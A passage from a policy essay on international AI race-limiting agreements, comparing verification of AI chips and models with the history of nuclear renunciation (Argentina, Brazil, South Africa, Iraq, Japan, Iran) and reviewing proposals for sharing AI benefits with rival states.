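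A ban on training would revive the old argument over who disarms first, because the country with the best models would still have them even if every country stopped on the same day. Chinese officials might see the treaty as a way to freeze an American lead, much as Stalin could see Baruch's plan as a way to preserve American knowledge of the bomb. American officials might object for the opposite reason, since Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead. Their plan therefore starts with transparency and other confidence-building steps and works up to the full ban.

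### Hidden work

Critics of a treaty worry most about secret projects, and a ban would make such a project more valuable. After five years, a hidden laboratory that progressed at a tenth of the normal speed would be four and a half years behind its rivals in an open race, but six months ahead of them if they had all stopped.

Scher and colleagues reply that advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers. They also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Verification is more promising here than under the Biological Weapons Convention, which gave nobody the right to inspect anything. But the Soviet bioweapons programme shows that a government can keep tens of thousands of people fairly quiet for years.

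Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections would not have to be perfect. In their example, a state should hold back even if it thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that its rival is racing. Under the less favourable assumption that a lone racer gets a payoff of 9, the state should hold back only if it puts that chance at 50 per cent or less. How reliable inspections must be therefore depends on how much a cheat could gain by winning alone.

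A country could also break the treaty openly. Because the draft lets members keep their chips, a government that expelled the inspectors might move quickly toward superintelligence. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give other countries a decade or more to respond, but everyone would lose far more of the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on inspection and the threat of punishment.

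### Better methods and lost benefits

Limits on computing power would weaken if researchers learned to train equally capable models with less of it. A cluster of 16 H100 chips running at half its maximum speed would need about four years to train a model using 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After three such years, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 54 days. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban some research as well as large training runs, although they accept that banning research is normally a bad idea.

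Progress may also come in sudden jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would not survive a new approach that needed far fewer chips. They also wanted countries to stop before AI could do much of AI research, because governments would otherwise have to police the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. That point may have passed, because AI developers now rely heavily on coding agents. A treaty signed now would probably need more intrusive inspections than the 2025 draft proposed.

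The remaining objection is that a ban would deprive people of new medicines, scientific discoveries and wealth. Supporters of a ban reply that people could keep using current AI, and that companies could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some benefits would be lost, but consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. A government that put the risk at one in a thousand might reasonably refuse to give up those benefits.

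A cheating government would lose some of these benefits too, since it could hardly sell drugs designed by a banned AI. It could still use that AI to plan cyberattacks or design weapons. A government that wanted wealth would therefore lose more from a ban than one that wanted military power, and rivals have more reason to fear the second kind.

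## How states able to build nuclear weapons made their renunciation believed

A country that banned superintelligence would still have its chips, engineers and existing models. Similarly, countries that give up nuclear weapons can keep the reactors, uranium plants and physicists that a weapons programme would need. A state that could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but has not done so has what is called nuclear latency. It can promise to go no further, but its rivals know it could change its mind.

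The hardest part of making a bomb is obtaining fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant also serve ordinary power stations. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann identified about 250 such sites in 33 countries since the 1940s, while only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

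Countries took about ten years on average to produce significant quantities of fissile material, according to the book's opening chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. Once a state has this material, it can make a crude bomb fairly easily. A state that has learned to build its own plants can replace them within a few years of an attack, because its scientists still know how to build them.

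### How close is too close?

Some governments deliberately stay close to having a nuclear weapon without building one, a strategy Ariel Levite called nuclear hedging in *Never Say Never Again*. A hedging government wants its enemies to believe that it will build a bomb if they attack but won't if they leave it alone. The assurance matters as much as the threat because, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out, "One more step and I shoot" works only on someone who expects to be safe after stopping.

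Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that it is hard for a state to make others believe both its threat to build a bomb and its promise not to. The threat isn't convincing if the state has little nuclear technology, and the promise isn't convincing if it has a great deal. *Leveraging Latency*, which compares Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, argues that a state is best placed to do both at around the point where it becomes able to produce fissile material. Beyond that, foreigners start to see a bomb as inevitable.

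Fuhrmann (2025) thinks a state can go further and still reassure others, as long as its leaders have not committed to building a bomb. In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, he calls a programme unrestrained if the leadership has decided to build a bomb, has made it a high priority with broad support at home, and does not intend to turn back. He counts other programmes as restrained, even if officials sometimes consider building one.

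To test this, Fuhrmann measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. He compared how voting changed in pairs where one state had acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant with how it changed in otherwise similar pairs where neither had. The rivals' positions became 8 to 12 per cent more similar over at least the next six years when the plant belonged to a restrained programme, and 10 to 32 per cent less similar when it belonged to an unrestrained one.

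UN votes measure trust only indirectly, since a government may vote with a neighbour out of fear. Restrained states may also have been getting on better with their rivals for other reasons. But the plants were much the same in both groups, so the opposite results suggest that rivals could often tell which kind of programme they faced. Rivals did not always make that judgement calmly, and Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants.

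Statistics of this kind can't show what persuaded a particular rival. Levite (2019) warned that research on states that turn back from nuclear weapons depends on good primary evidence, and several governments have since left plenty of it.

### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s, military governments ruled both Argentina and Brazil. Neither country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Both worked on sensitive technology that foreigners could not inspect. They also reserved the right to develop "peaceful" nuclear explosives, supposedly for jobs such as digging canals, although such a device is hard to tell from a bomb. Both still claimed this right when civilians returned to power, according to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear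 Mistrust*.

In 1977 the American congressman Paul Findley suggested that Argentina and Brazil renounce all nuclear explosives and inspect each other's plants. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), a history based on Argentine, Brazilian and German archives, describes the response. Argentina's foreign ministry liked the idea, partly because it might ease foreign pressure. Brazilian officials dismissed it as a private citizen's initiative, and the Carter administration was sceptical too.

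Fourteen years later the two countries agreed to something very similar. By then they had settled a bitter dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and Brazil had quietly helped Argentina during its 1982 war with Britain over the Falkland Islands. After that war, both armies worried more about powers outside South America than about each other. Civilian governments took over in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985.

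The two governments then opened their most sensitive sites to each other. A Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Argentines visited the Brazilian plant at Aramar the following year, according to a chronology from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. In September 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, threw a spadeful of lime onto an intended nuclear test site in the Amazon to mark its closure. Closing the site was a small but well-chosen sacrifice, because Brazil needed it only if it meant to set off a nuclear explosion.

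In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil promised not to test, make or acquire any nuclear explosive device. They set up a joint agency, ABACC, whose Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and whose Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. An article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International points out that the inspectors have a motive to be thorough, because they would be the neighbours of any new nuclear power. The IAEA joined the arrangement under a further agreement that took effect in March 1994.

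Getting from the first visit to full international inspection therefore took almost seven years. To be believed, each government gave up its secrecy and the option of building nuclear explosives, but kept its plants. Brazil still operates nine sensitive fuel facilities. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018) reported that nobody abroad was worried about a bomb in either country. Some of the people behind that assessment had worked on the arrangement, but few outsiders would dispute their conclusion.

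Mutual inspection only partly explains why Argentina and Brazil came to believe each other's renunciation. When US congressman Paul Findley proposed it, the two governments were still suspicious of each other, and the proposal failed. Inspection became possible once they had fewer disputes, and it then let each check that the other's improved behaviour extended to its laboratories.

### South Africa and Iraq

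South Africa and Iraq both destroyed weapons secretly in the early 1990s, without foreign witnesses. Outsiders came to believe South Africa within about two years but still did not believe Iraq twelve years later, when the United States invaded it.

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear bombs and then dismantled them all. It had six when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered their destruction. In July 1991, when the work was nearly complete, South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without disclosing that it had built the bombs. The government gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. Inspectors found no proof that the list was incomplete, but foreign governments still suspected that South Africa was hiding a weapons programme.

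On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament about the country's nuclear bombs. His government let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit any site they had reason to see and interview the people who had worked on the programme. Officials had shredded the weapon designs but kept the enrichment plant's operating records, so inspectors could compare the amount of uranium the plant should have produced with the amount in storage. The inspectors also watched workers seal two test shafts in the Kalahari desert. By that autumn the IAEA had found no sign that anything was missing.

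De Klerk's account was also plausible because South Africa had less reason to want a bomb. The Cuban troops it had fought in Angola had gone home, the Cold War was over, and apartheid was ending. Some observers suspect that his government mainly wanted to avoid leaving nuclear weapons to Nelson Mandela's African National Congress, which would have given it a strong reason to make sure the bombs were really gone. Most foreign governments believed South Africa even though it kept roughly 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs.

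After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, a United Nations resolution of April 1991 required it to disarm. Saddam Hussein's officials first hid parts of their weapons programmes. That summer they secretly destroyed much of what they had hidden, and kept poor records. Suppose an army has made 100 shells, destroys them all, and can document the destruction of only 60. Inspectors can confirm those 60, but a suspicious government will keep asking about the other 40, and it won't be able to tell from the army's answer whether they were destroyed.

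Iraq made things much worse by continuing to lie. Until 1995 it denied having made biological weapons, and that year a senior official's defection forced it to admit more. By then, inspectors had good reason to doubt anything Iraqi officials told them. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The invasion began thirteen days later. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons when the war began. The sceptics were right that Iraq had kept a small part of the old programme. An Iraqi scientist, Mahdi Obeidi, had buried centrifuge parts in his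 garden on orders from Saddam Hussein's family.

Saddam had a reason to leave some doubt. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had worried about Iran discovering how weak Iraq was. Fuhrmann calls this strategy "deterrence by doubt", in which enemies hold back because they can't be sure that a state has no bomb. But Iran and the United States were watching the same behaviour, and Saddam needed them to draw opposite conclusions.

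More openness might not have saved Saddam Hussein. The Iraq Liberation Act of 1998 made it American policy to support his removal. Evidence that he had disarmed was unlikely to sway officials who wanted him gone whatever he did about his weapons, and he had little reason to expect a reward for providing it.

### Japan and Iran

In 1967 Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Satō, announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them onto its territory. Parliament endorsed these three principles in a 1971 resolution but never made them law. Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976 and admits IAEA inspectors to its nuclear sites.

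Japan gave up very little technology. It can enrich uranium and separate plutonium, and it owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, with most of it stored in Britain and France and more than 8 tonnes in Japan. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb, so the domestic stock alone could supply about a thousand bombs. China has complained about this at the United Nations.

The principles do not explain much of Japan's reputation. In 2010 a panel appointed by the Japanese government confirmed that earlier governments had tacitly let American ships bring nuclear weapons into Japanese ports, in violation of the third principle. The disclosure did little to change foreign opinion about whether Japan would build its own. Inspections and the alliance with the United States mattered more. The United States promises to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so Japan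 has less need of a bomb and could lose its protector by building one. President Trump has weakened this restraint by suggesting in the past that Japan might get its own nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann wrote in 2025 that nobody thought Japan was racing to build a bomb, and in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026) still placed Japan among the countries best able to reassure others. But foreign governments believe only that Japan is not racing to build a bomb now, which is narrower than Satō's promise. Satoshi Morimoto, a former Japanese defence minister, has said that the country's nuclear technology has "very great defensive deterrent functions". As American vice-president, Joe Biden warned Xi Jinping that Japan could build a bomb "virtually overnight" if China did not help restrain North Korea. Both remarks make sense only if Japan might break its promise when circumstances change.

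Iran promised at least as much in words. Its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, declared that Islam forbids nuclear weapons. Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in a 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers it pledged never to seek such weapons under any circumstances. But foreigners could not know whether Khamenei would keep to his ruling in an emergency, and other Iranian officials praised their nuclear technology as a deterrent, much as Morimoto had. Iran had also concealed nuclear work before. It acknowledged its enrichment plant at Natanz only after others exposed it in 2002, and in 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive until 2003.

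The 2015 agreement gave other governments time to respond even if every Iranian promise was false, so they did not have to trust Khamenei. Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage, gave up some 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and filled the core of a reactor at Arak with concrete. Inspectors monitored its enrichment plants closely. American officials estimated that Iran would now need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

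The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, but Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. A year later, Iran began to exceed the limits. By 2021 it was restricting inspectors and enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. In 2024 the American secretary of state said that Iran could make enough material for a bomb in one or two weeks.

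In March 2025, American intelligence officials still judged that Iran was not building a bomb. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA later acknowledged that Iran had no structured weapons programme, according to a commentary in Global Security Review. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, a date given by the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026). That June, American and Iranian officials signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the head of the IAEA said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

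Inspections had not resumed at Iran's bombed sites by 19 November. The IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter were at an undamaged power station, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day of the first Israeli attack. With further enrichment, that amount would be enough for about ten bombs. The agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

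The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. They also left Iran's rivals knowing far less about its uranium and gave its leaders a stronger reason to want a bomb. An Iranian renunciation of nuclear weapons would now be harder to check than it was in 2016.

### What made the difference

All these governments said they did not want nuclear weapons, so that statement can't explain why outsiders believed only some of them.

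| | Outside inspection | Weapons, plants or material given up | Protection by an ally | Change in politics at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Believed** | | | | |
| Argentina and Brazil | By each other and the IAEA | Very little | No | Civilians replaced military rulers |
| South Africa | By the IAEA | All its bombs, but not all its uranium | No | Apartheid was ending |
| Japan | By the IAEA | Very little | Yes | No |
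| **Not believed** | | | | |
| Iraq | By the UN and the IAEA, with a gap of almost four years | Almost everything | No | No |
| Iran | By the IAEA, with shrinking access from 2021 | A great deal by 2016, most of it later replaced | No | No |

Giving up facilities was neither necessary nor enough for a state to be believed. Japan was believed although it gave up far less than Iraq, which the United States invaded. Inspection looks closer to necessary, because in every case where belief lasted, inspectors had steady access and could compare what they saw with a full account of the state's nuclear activities. But inspection was not enough either, since Iran admitted inspectors to its enrichment plants for years and Israel's government never accepted that Iran had changed its aims.

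The states whose pledges outsiders believed also had less reason to want a bomb than before. Argentina and Brazil had stopped preparing to fight each other, South Africa's border wars were over, and Japan had a protector. Iraq and Iran, by contrast, still had dangerous enemies. Inspectors could show what a country possessed, but foreigners needed some other reason to think it would not want more later.

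Five cases are too few to show that inspections led rivals to believe a renunciation, especially as honest governments are more likely to admit inspectors. The rivals also differed in how much they stood to lose if a pledge proved false. Israeli leaders describe an Iranian bomb as a threat to their country's existence, so they would need to be much surer of Iran's restraint than most governments needed to be of South Africa's.

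These precedents are rather discouraging for the United States and China. Neither has an ally strong enough to restrain it, and neither will change its system of government to reassure the other. They could settle some of their disputes, as Argentina and Brazil did over the dams, but Taiwan would be much harder to settle. Their pledges would therefore have to depend more on inspection than those in South America did, and AI is harder to inspect than nuclear technology.

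### From uranium to chips

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies to see why governments manage to limit some and not others. They found that it depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Wide use matters because inspectors will see many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

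Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel or bomb material. But the technology has few uses, and nuclear plants are usually separate from other facilities. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but they did not expect the inspectors to learn much about the rest of West Germany's defences. They also thought inspectors could show Moscow that there was no secret West German bomb and so no reason to attack. Admitting inspectors is a good signal because an honest state loses little by it, while a cheat risks exposure.

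By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s but failed to agree. The Soviets wanted the ban to include the American space shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. By then both countries used satellites for many purposes. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban and that inspections might reveal too much about American forces.

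Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be at least as hard to control as satellites, because its military and civilian uses are closely intertwined. An inspector who learned enough to rule out a dangerous project might also learn about the country's war plans and how its best companies operate.

That seems too pessimistic about the hardware. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large clusters of AI chips between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, which is very hard to monitor. Thousands of chips need a building, electricity and cooling, and they come from few suppliers. In one way they are easier to watch than uranium, because a large data centre is much harder to hide than Iran's missing stockpile, which would fit on a truck.

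| | Fissile material | AI chips | Models, data and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a state need it? | Yes, every nuclear bomb contains some | Yes, but better methods reduce the number needed | Yes |
| Can an inspector measure it? | Yes, in kilograms | An inspector can count chips, but finds it harder to tell what they have computed | Hardly at all |
| Who else uses it? | Mainly power stations and research reactors | Companies, scientists and armed forces | Almost everyone who uses computers |
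| Can a state hide it? | Easily in storage, less easily during production | Not easily in large numbers | Very easily, since a copy fits on a few disks |

The biggest weakness of an AI agreement modelled on nuclear inspection is that inspectors could count a state's chips without learning what dangerous models it has. The amount of uranium in a bomb depends mostly on physics, so 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium are about as dangerous today as they were in 1991. But the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year. South Africa could account for its uranium to prove that it had destroyed its bombs, whereas a government that claimed to have deleted a dangerous model could account for every chip and still have a hidden copy.

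Some lessons from nuclear renunciation apply to AI. A government should have its chips counted early, while its rivals have no particular reason to suspect it, and should keep complete records even of abandoned projects. It also helps to give up things that are useful only for breaking the pledge, as Brazil did with its nuclear test site, though AI has few such things.

Rivals would also have to agree on how much checking is enough, which is partly a political decision. In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspection.

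Inspectors have to find a violation early enough for others to react. Suppose a state needs three months to turn diverted uranium into a bomb. If inspectors check its uranium every month, its rivals have at least two months to respond. If they check only every four months, the bomb may be finished before anyone notices. Large AI training runs also take months, so frequent checks could provide a similar warning. But a government that already has a powerful model may need only days to put it to a new use.

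Because of these difficulties, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to limit what states do with AI than what they build. Such an agreement would need far less inspection but, as they acknowledge, other states could respond only after the damage was done. A country could recover from a cyberattack on its power grid and then retaliate, but it might have no way to respond to a rival that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

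## Promising rivals a share of the benefits

A promise to share benefits is the easiest of the four pledges to check while it is being kept, because a finance ministry knows whether a payment has arrived, whereas inspectors may never be able to confirm what a rival's data centres have computed. The promise also addresses the fear that even a peaceful winner of the AI race might keep the new medicines, the new industries and most of the world's future income. A government that expects this has a reason to race even if it never expects an invasion.

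Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) argue in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that sharing could weaken states' reason to race by making it less harmful to lose. A state that would receive a large part of the winner's gains might do better to cut its own AI spending and wait for its share than to compete in a dangerous race.

The two evenly matched states in the no-first-dash example show how large the effect could be. Each valued winning at 100 and losing at zero. When each put the loss from a catastrophe at 100, each sprinted whatever the other did. Now suppose the winner gives the loser part of its 100.

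| Winner keeps | Loser receives | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival sprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Sprint | Sprint |
| 70 | 30 | Hold back | Sprint |
| 60 | 40 | Hold back | Hold back |

With a share of 30, each state would sprint only if it were more than 63 per cent sure that the other was sprinting, and with a share of 40, neither would sprint. But this works only if each state believes that the other would hand over the share. A state that expected to give up 30 if it won and receive nothing if it lost would sprint regardless.

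Some kinds of sharing could make a race worse. Dennis and colleagues cite a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a leading state shares technology with one that is behind. This narrows the gap, so a state that had given up on winning may decide to compete. Sharing money or medicines carries less of this risk than sharing training methods.

There is also a moral case for sharing that doesn't depend on rivalry. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They cite the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died in births that the forceps might have made safe. One of their five arguments rests on human rights, and they accept that it loses force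 once people's basic needs are met. The human rights argument is therefore a weak basis for deciding how much of the gains a rival great power should receive, though it strongly supports sending medicine to a poor village.

### What a government can share

Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI. A suspicious rival cares most about what it could do with each benefit and whether it could keep it.

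| | What the receiver gains | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Anything money can buy, including things unrelated to AI | It can stop future payments but can't easily recover past ones |
| Access to models over the internet | The use of AI it could not build, within limits the provider sets | Yes, within minutes |
| Downloadable weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) | Its own copy, which it can modify and run in private if it has enough chips | No, though the copy becomes outdated |
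| Computing power | The means to train and run its own models | Easily if it rents the power online, but not if the chips are on its territory |
| Scientific results | Drug designs, crop varieties or methods that its own industry can use | No |

A giver prefers benefits it can withdraw if the receiver breaks the bargain, while the receiver prefers ones that would outlast a breach by the giver. No item in the table satisfies both preferences.

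*Sharing the AI Windfall* also distinguishes sharing benefits, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from sharing power, which strengthens the receiver against the giver. If Washington wanted China to stop developing its most advanced AI, benefits such as cheap medicines would probably not be enough. China might also want a say in how the American systems were used, or technology that improved its own defences.

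### Western proposals

The earliest detailed proposal was for companies, rather than governments, to make the promise. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only economically transformative breakthroughs in AI could produce them. Suppose a clause took 20 per cent of profits above 1 per cent of world output. If world output were $120 trillion, the threshold would be $1.2 trillion, and a company with profits of $2.2 trillion would pay $200 billion, or about $25 for every person alive.

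A company might sign such a clause now because it will probably never have to pay. A percentage, unlike a fixed sum, also keeps pace with economic growth. But directors have duties to shareholders, who would have the most reason to resist the payment when it became large. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, well before any windfall.

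In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes an agreement among governments. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undermining the agreement. Sharing would compensate members for the burden of regulation. States that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips, and the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe wants the receiving countries to choose their benefits, such as subsidised access to models, computing power to run them, training or cash.

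O'Keefe left open whether only democracies could join. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies seek "robust military superiority (the stick)" while offering "to distribute the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot)" to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. The coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be isolated and better off accepting the same bargain.

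The offer is flawed as reassurance because it comes with the military superiority that frightens the rival. A Chinese official could reasonably read it as terms of surrender. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, also doubts that China would need the bargain. DeepSeek's R1 model was almost as good as OpenAI's o1 when it came out, and China may eventually make the chips it now has to import. If China can catch up by itself, the coalition has less to offer and less time to offer it.

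The newest version, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), is more specific about both parts. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also help defend each other and coordinate drug approvals so that patients got new drugs sooner. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei would ideally like the whole world to join eventually. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and China's leaders would probably see that condition as a threat to their rule. Amodei also says a country with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind would be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. A Chinese planner who believed this would see faster drug approvals as little compensation for being so far behind.

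Other proposals would make the project joint from the start, to avoid relying on the winner. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a treaty organisation that would develop advanced AI and distribute the benefits equitably among its members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which could build or buy AI systems for people whom companies serve badly. More speculatively, giving states a legitimate route to powerful AI might make competition between them less dangerous.

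The 2025 proposals are less inclusive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a project led by the United States with its allies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that middle powers pool their resources, as European countries did to build Airbus. It says the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and warns these countries to act before they become more dependent. Either project might reassure its members, but neither would include China.

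A treaty that gave China part-ownership of a joint project would be stronger than a promise to pay it later, but the government hosting the computers could still seize them. China would be safer if part of the project ran on Chinese territory and Chinese engineers could keep that part running after a dispute. American officials would object to this arrangement because China could continue without them.

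### China's offers

China also promises to share, and presents its offers alongside its older pledge never to seek hegemony. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (July 2025) describes AI as an "international public good". Under the plan, countries that lead in AI should help developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and datasets. The plan also supports cross-border open-source communities and the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, but leaves each government to decide what is sensitive.

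That September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), which calls for five "campaigns" to use AI in public services, research, industry, culture and education. It specifies no funding, deadlines or binding duties, so a government that never meant to share anything could have issued the same text. An American partnership announced in 2024, by contrast, pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries. That is a small sum for such an aim, but outsiders can check whether the money was spent.

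China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. In June 2026, its foreign ministry still described this as an announced initiative, and a spokesperson said that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (Global Times, 2026). The organisation could make China's offers more believable if it had a budget that other members controlled.

The downloadable models are more substantial. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies have released the weights of many of their models, and nobody can take back copies that have been downloaded. A hospital in Kenya that has one can keep using it even if China and Kenya fall out. Anyone can also test the models' capabilities, so foreigners can verify what is being shared.

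Giving models away is weaker evidence of restraint when a company is behind, because it then has good commercial reasons to do so. Free models attract users and make it harder for the leader to charge high prices. China's offer to share its models resembles its 1964 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, which also gave up little at the time. A better test would come if a Chinese company took the lead and had to decide whether to release a model that no American company could match. Even then, foreigners could not be sure that the company wasn't holding back a stronger model.

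These offers are also aimed mainly at developing countries. They may win China friends there, but they give American officials who worry about Chinese military power little reason to feel safer. The American offers also leave out the rivals they would need to reassure. In January 2025, the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude offered them in most of the world but not in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Later that year, Anthropic also barred companies majority-owned from such countries, wherever they are based, as Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf.

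### Atoms for Peace

O'Keefe and Amodei both take inspiration from Atoms for Peace, the programme President Dwight Eisenhower announced at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The Soviet Union would be a partner, so the offer was to a rival as well as to poorer countries.

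Two days later Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position, a calculation Soviet leaders could also make. The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA, with the Soviet Union as a member, but it never became the large fuel bank Eisenhower had described. Meanwhile the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The offer may have created some goodwill, but it gave Moscow no reason to think the United States was exercising restraint.

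The United States helped dozens of other countries build research reactors, supplied the fuel and trained their scientists. In 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned his American counterpart, John Foster Dulles, that reactors would also spread the material for bombs. His warning proved correct in 1974, when India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States its heavy water, on the condition of peaceful use. India called the test a peaceful explosion. The United States also supplied Iran's first reactor, which started up in 1967 and ran on highly enriched uranium.

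Researchers disagree about how much harm the sharing did. In 2009 Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that the link between nuclear energy and weapons is weaker than people assume. A country with foreign-built power stations finds it harder to hide a bomb project, and sanctions can hurt it more.

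The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the offer into a bargain. Article IV affirmed that countries renouncing nuclear weapons could still use nuclear energy peacefully. It also committed all members to help with "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". But the article did not specify how much they had to share, and supplier countries later restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. O'Keefe acknowledges that many people in poorer countries think they received less than they were promised.

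Some customers found their suppliers unreliable. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel India's power station at Tarapur for 30 years. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress passed a law that barred such exports to countries without full inspections, and American deliveries stopped in the early 1980s. Iran lent $1 billion towards a French enrichment plant in the 1970s and acquired an indirect stake of 10 per cent. After the 1979 revolution the two countries fell out, and Iran never received any of the plant's uranium. Iranian officials have cited this broken promise ever since as a reason for Iran to enrich its own uranium, which is what its rivals most wanted to prevent.

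### Paying before the race is over

France needed little from Iran by the 1980s, and a state with a decisive lead in AI might need nothing from anyone. Any promise to share after winning therefore faces the commitment problem. The earlier example of states A and B shows how much the timing could matter. B is sure that A will gain a decisive lead unless B attacks. B loses 10 if it attacks and 100 if A dominates it.

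| What A offers | How likely B must think A's restraint before it holds back |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
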